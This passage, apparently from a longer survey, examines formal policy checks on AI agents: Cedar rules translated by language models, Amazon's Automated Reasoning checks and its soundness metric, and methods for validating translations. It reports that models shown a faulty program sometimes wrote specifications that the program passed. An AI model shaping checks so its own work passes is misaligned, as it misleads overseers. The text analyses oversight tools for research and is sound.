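In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) start from what an agent's developer already has: the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and any written policies. Their program derives the Cedar vocabulary from the tool definitions, and a language model proposes the rules. Cedar's own tools reject rules that contain syntax errors, contradict each other or have no effect. Another language model judges whether the rules match the original text.

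Mondl and colleagues tested this on an agent that works with electronic medical records. Earlier researchers had written a policy of 88 rules for it and programmed 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues automatically translated the policy into Cedar rules, added some constraints from the earlier researchers' software, and replayed recorded runs to see how many the Cedar rules would block. In one set of 300 runs, the hand-programmed rules had already prevented every violation of the 23 rules they covered. The Cedar rules blocked 167 of these runs.

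Mondl and colleagues attribute the extra blocks to the wider coverage of their rules. But the number of blocks doesn't show how many were correct. The Cedar rules stopped 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record, as well as 82 runs that only read data. A rule set that blocked every change, whether or not the policy allowed it, would have stopped all 86. Mondl and colleagues measured coverage and did not test whether the agent could still do its job.

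The coverage also has gaps. When the agent used basic web requests instead of purpose-built tools, the Cedar rules blocked only 30% of runs, while the earlier researchers had found violations in 39%. Mondl and colleagues nevertheless describe their block rate as consistently higher than the earlier violation rate.

### What 99% soundness means

Amazon's cloud division sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a written policy. A language model translates the policy into logic once, and experts can then correct the translation. For each answer, three language models separately translate the facts and the conclusion. The service approves the answer only if the three translations agree and a solver proves that the conclusion follows from the policy.

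An and colleagues report that the service's soundness exceeds 99%, where soundness is one minus the share of *all decisions* that are wrong approvals. They tested 563 answers three times each, with policy translations that nobody had corrected. The table compares the service with three language-model judges that had to be unanimous, and with LINC, an earlier system that translates text into first-order logic.

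| | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Approvals that were right | Valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service | 179 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Language-model judges | 396 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| LINC | 76 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |

A checker that never approved anything would have 100% soundness, and An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention. They chose it because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. Someone about to act on an approval needs to know what share of approvals are wrong. The service's advantage over the judges is much smaller by that measure than by soundness. About one in 18 of its approvals was wrong, compared with one in 13 of theirs.

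Human correction seems to help. On the airline's refund policy, several hours of it reduced wrong approvals from two to none and raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. But the test had only 62 answers, 18 of which the service should have rejected, and people had used some of the test cases while correcting the policy.

### Why check formally at all?

Although the rules can be wrong, their assumptions are easier to find than those a language model makes when an operator asks it whether the plan looks acceptable. Asking the model would take less work than using the logic. But anyone can read the one-line contract of No-Flown, and someone who knows about the overnight update can see that it is false.

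*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) includes a test of this alternative, in which a language model judged whether 206 programs met their specifications. The model gave a verdict on every program, but each verdict was "an opinion, with no checkable artifact".

A solver's answer comes with evidence that people can check. An and colleagues describe a park that charges $50, with a lower price in the low season, a discount for seniors and a complicated system of credits. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this is not enough for a low-season visit. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, accepted that answer. The solver found that the senior could afford the visit by first buying 15 credits for $9, which brings the total with tax to $35.34, and anyone can confirm this with a calculator.

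Formal rules also make mistakes easier to reproduce and correct. VEPA always reaches the same decision when given the same completed form. When Amazon's service checked an answer about denied boarding, it reported that the facts contradicted the policy and returned the two conflicting rules, which showed the experts what to fix. In AutoCedar, if a reviewer decides that "the producer" means only this album's producer, they send back the translation of that one sentence. The other approvals stand, and AutoCedar checks the new rules against the whole revised target.

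The rules take little work in domains where they change slowly. He et al. spent a few hours per domain on their rules, including correcting wrong ones and adding missing ones, and then reused the rules for every task.

### When a proof earns too much trust

People who see "verified" may stop asking about the assumptions. Even experts overlook gaps in a specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It requires every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had rated this specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

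The risk is greater if a language model sees the plan while it writes the rules. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that models given a faulty program sometimes wrote a specification that the program passed. Most of these specifications reproduced the program's mistake rather than just being too weak to catch it. AutoCedar avoids this problem by settling the target before anyone writes the rules.

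One reply is to test the specification. Lahiri describes a method that takes examples of correct behaviour, changes the outputs, and counts how many changed outputs the specification rejects. This method exposed the empty-list gap. People can also judge concrete cases more easily than formulas. In a small study that Lahiri cites, 15 professional developers approved or rejected example results chosen to distinguish between possible meanings of a request. Their success at judging AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%.

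Clearer descriptions help too. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that describes in readable form which requests a set of access rules allows. In a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest part of the task from 39% to 93%.

Other researchers try to check the translation automatically. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a sentence into logic, back into ordinary language and into logic again, then test whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, there is an error in the process. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the translation is correct, because a model could make the same mistake twice. *FOL-Proof* (2026) instead derives possible readings of a sentence by linguistic analysis and certifies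 a formula that matches one of them, so the certificate depends on every derived reading being acceptable.

In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) require less than a perfect translation. A rule an operator enforces may be stricter than intended but must not be weaker. An assumption a proof relies on may be weaker than the truth but must not be stronger. For the flown-flights check, a safe contract would guarantee only that the customer had flown nothing as of last night's update. With that contract, the prover could no longer certify the cancellation plan.

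The method starts with several candidate formulas. For the rule that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated, one candidate requires a certificate and a signed token, another requires only a certificate, and another accepts any valid credentials. A solver orders the candidates from strict to lenient. The program then moves towards more lenient candidates to find a rule to enforce, and at each step a language model judges whether the extra cases the more lenient candidate allows would still satisfy the original sentence. If the model wrongly rejects those cases, the rule is stricter than necessary, but a violation can get through only if the model wrongly accepts them.

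In 20 cloud-security cases that experts judged, this method always chose a safe formula, while a majority vote among the candidates chose unsafe formulas in five cases. Without the ordering, the same language model chose an unsafe formula in five cases and rejected every candidate in six. In another 152 cases, Acar and Goldweber confirmed that the full method made three unsafe choices. There may be more, because they inspected only the choices that a language model had flagged.

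All these methods test the translation but not the tools. To find out whether No-Flown reads old data, an operator has to compare its answers with the airline's current records.
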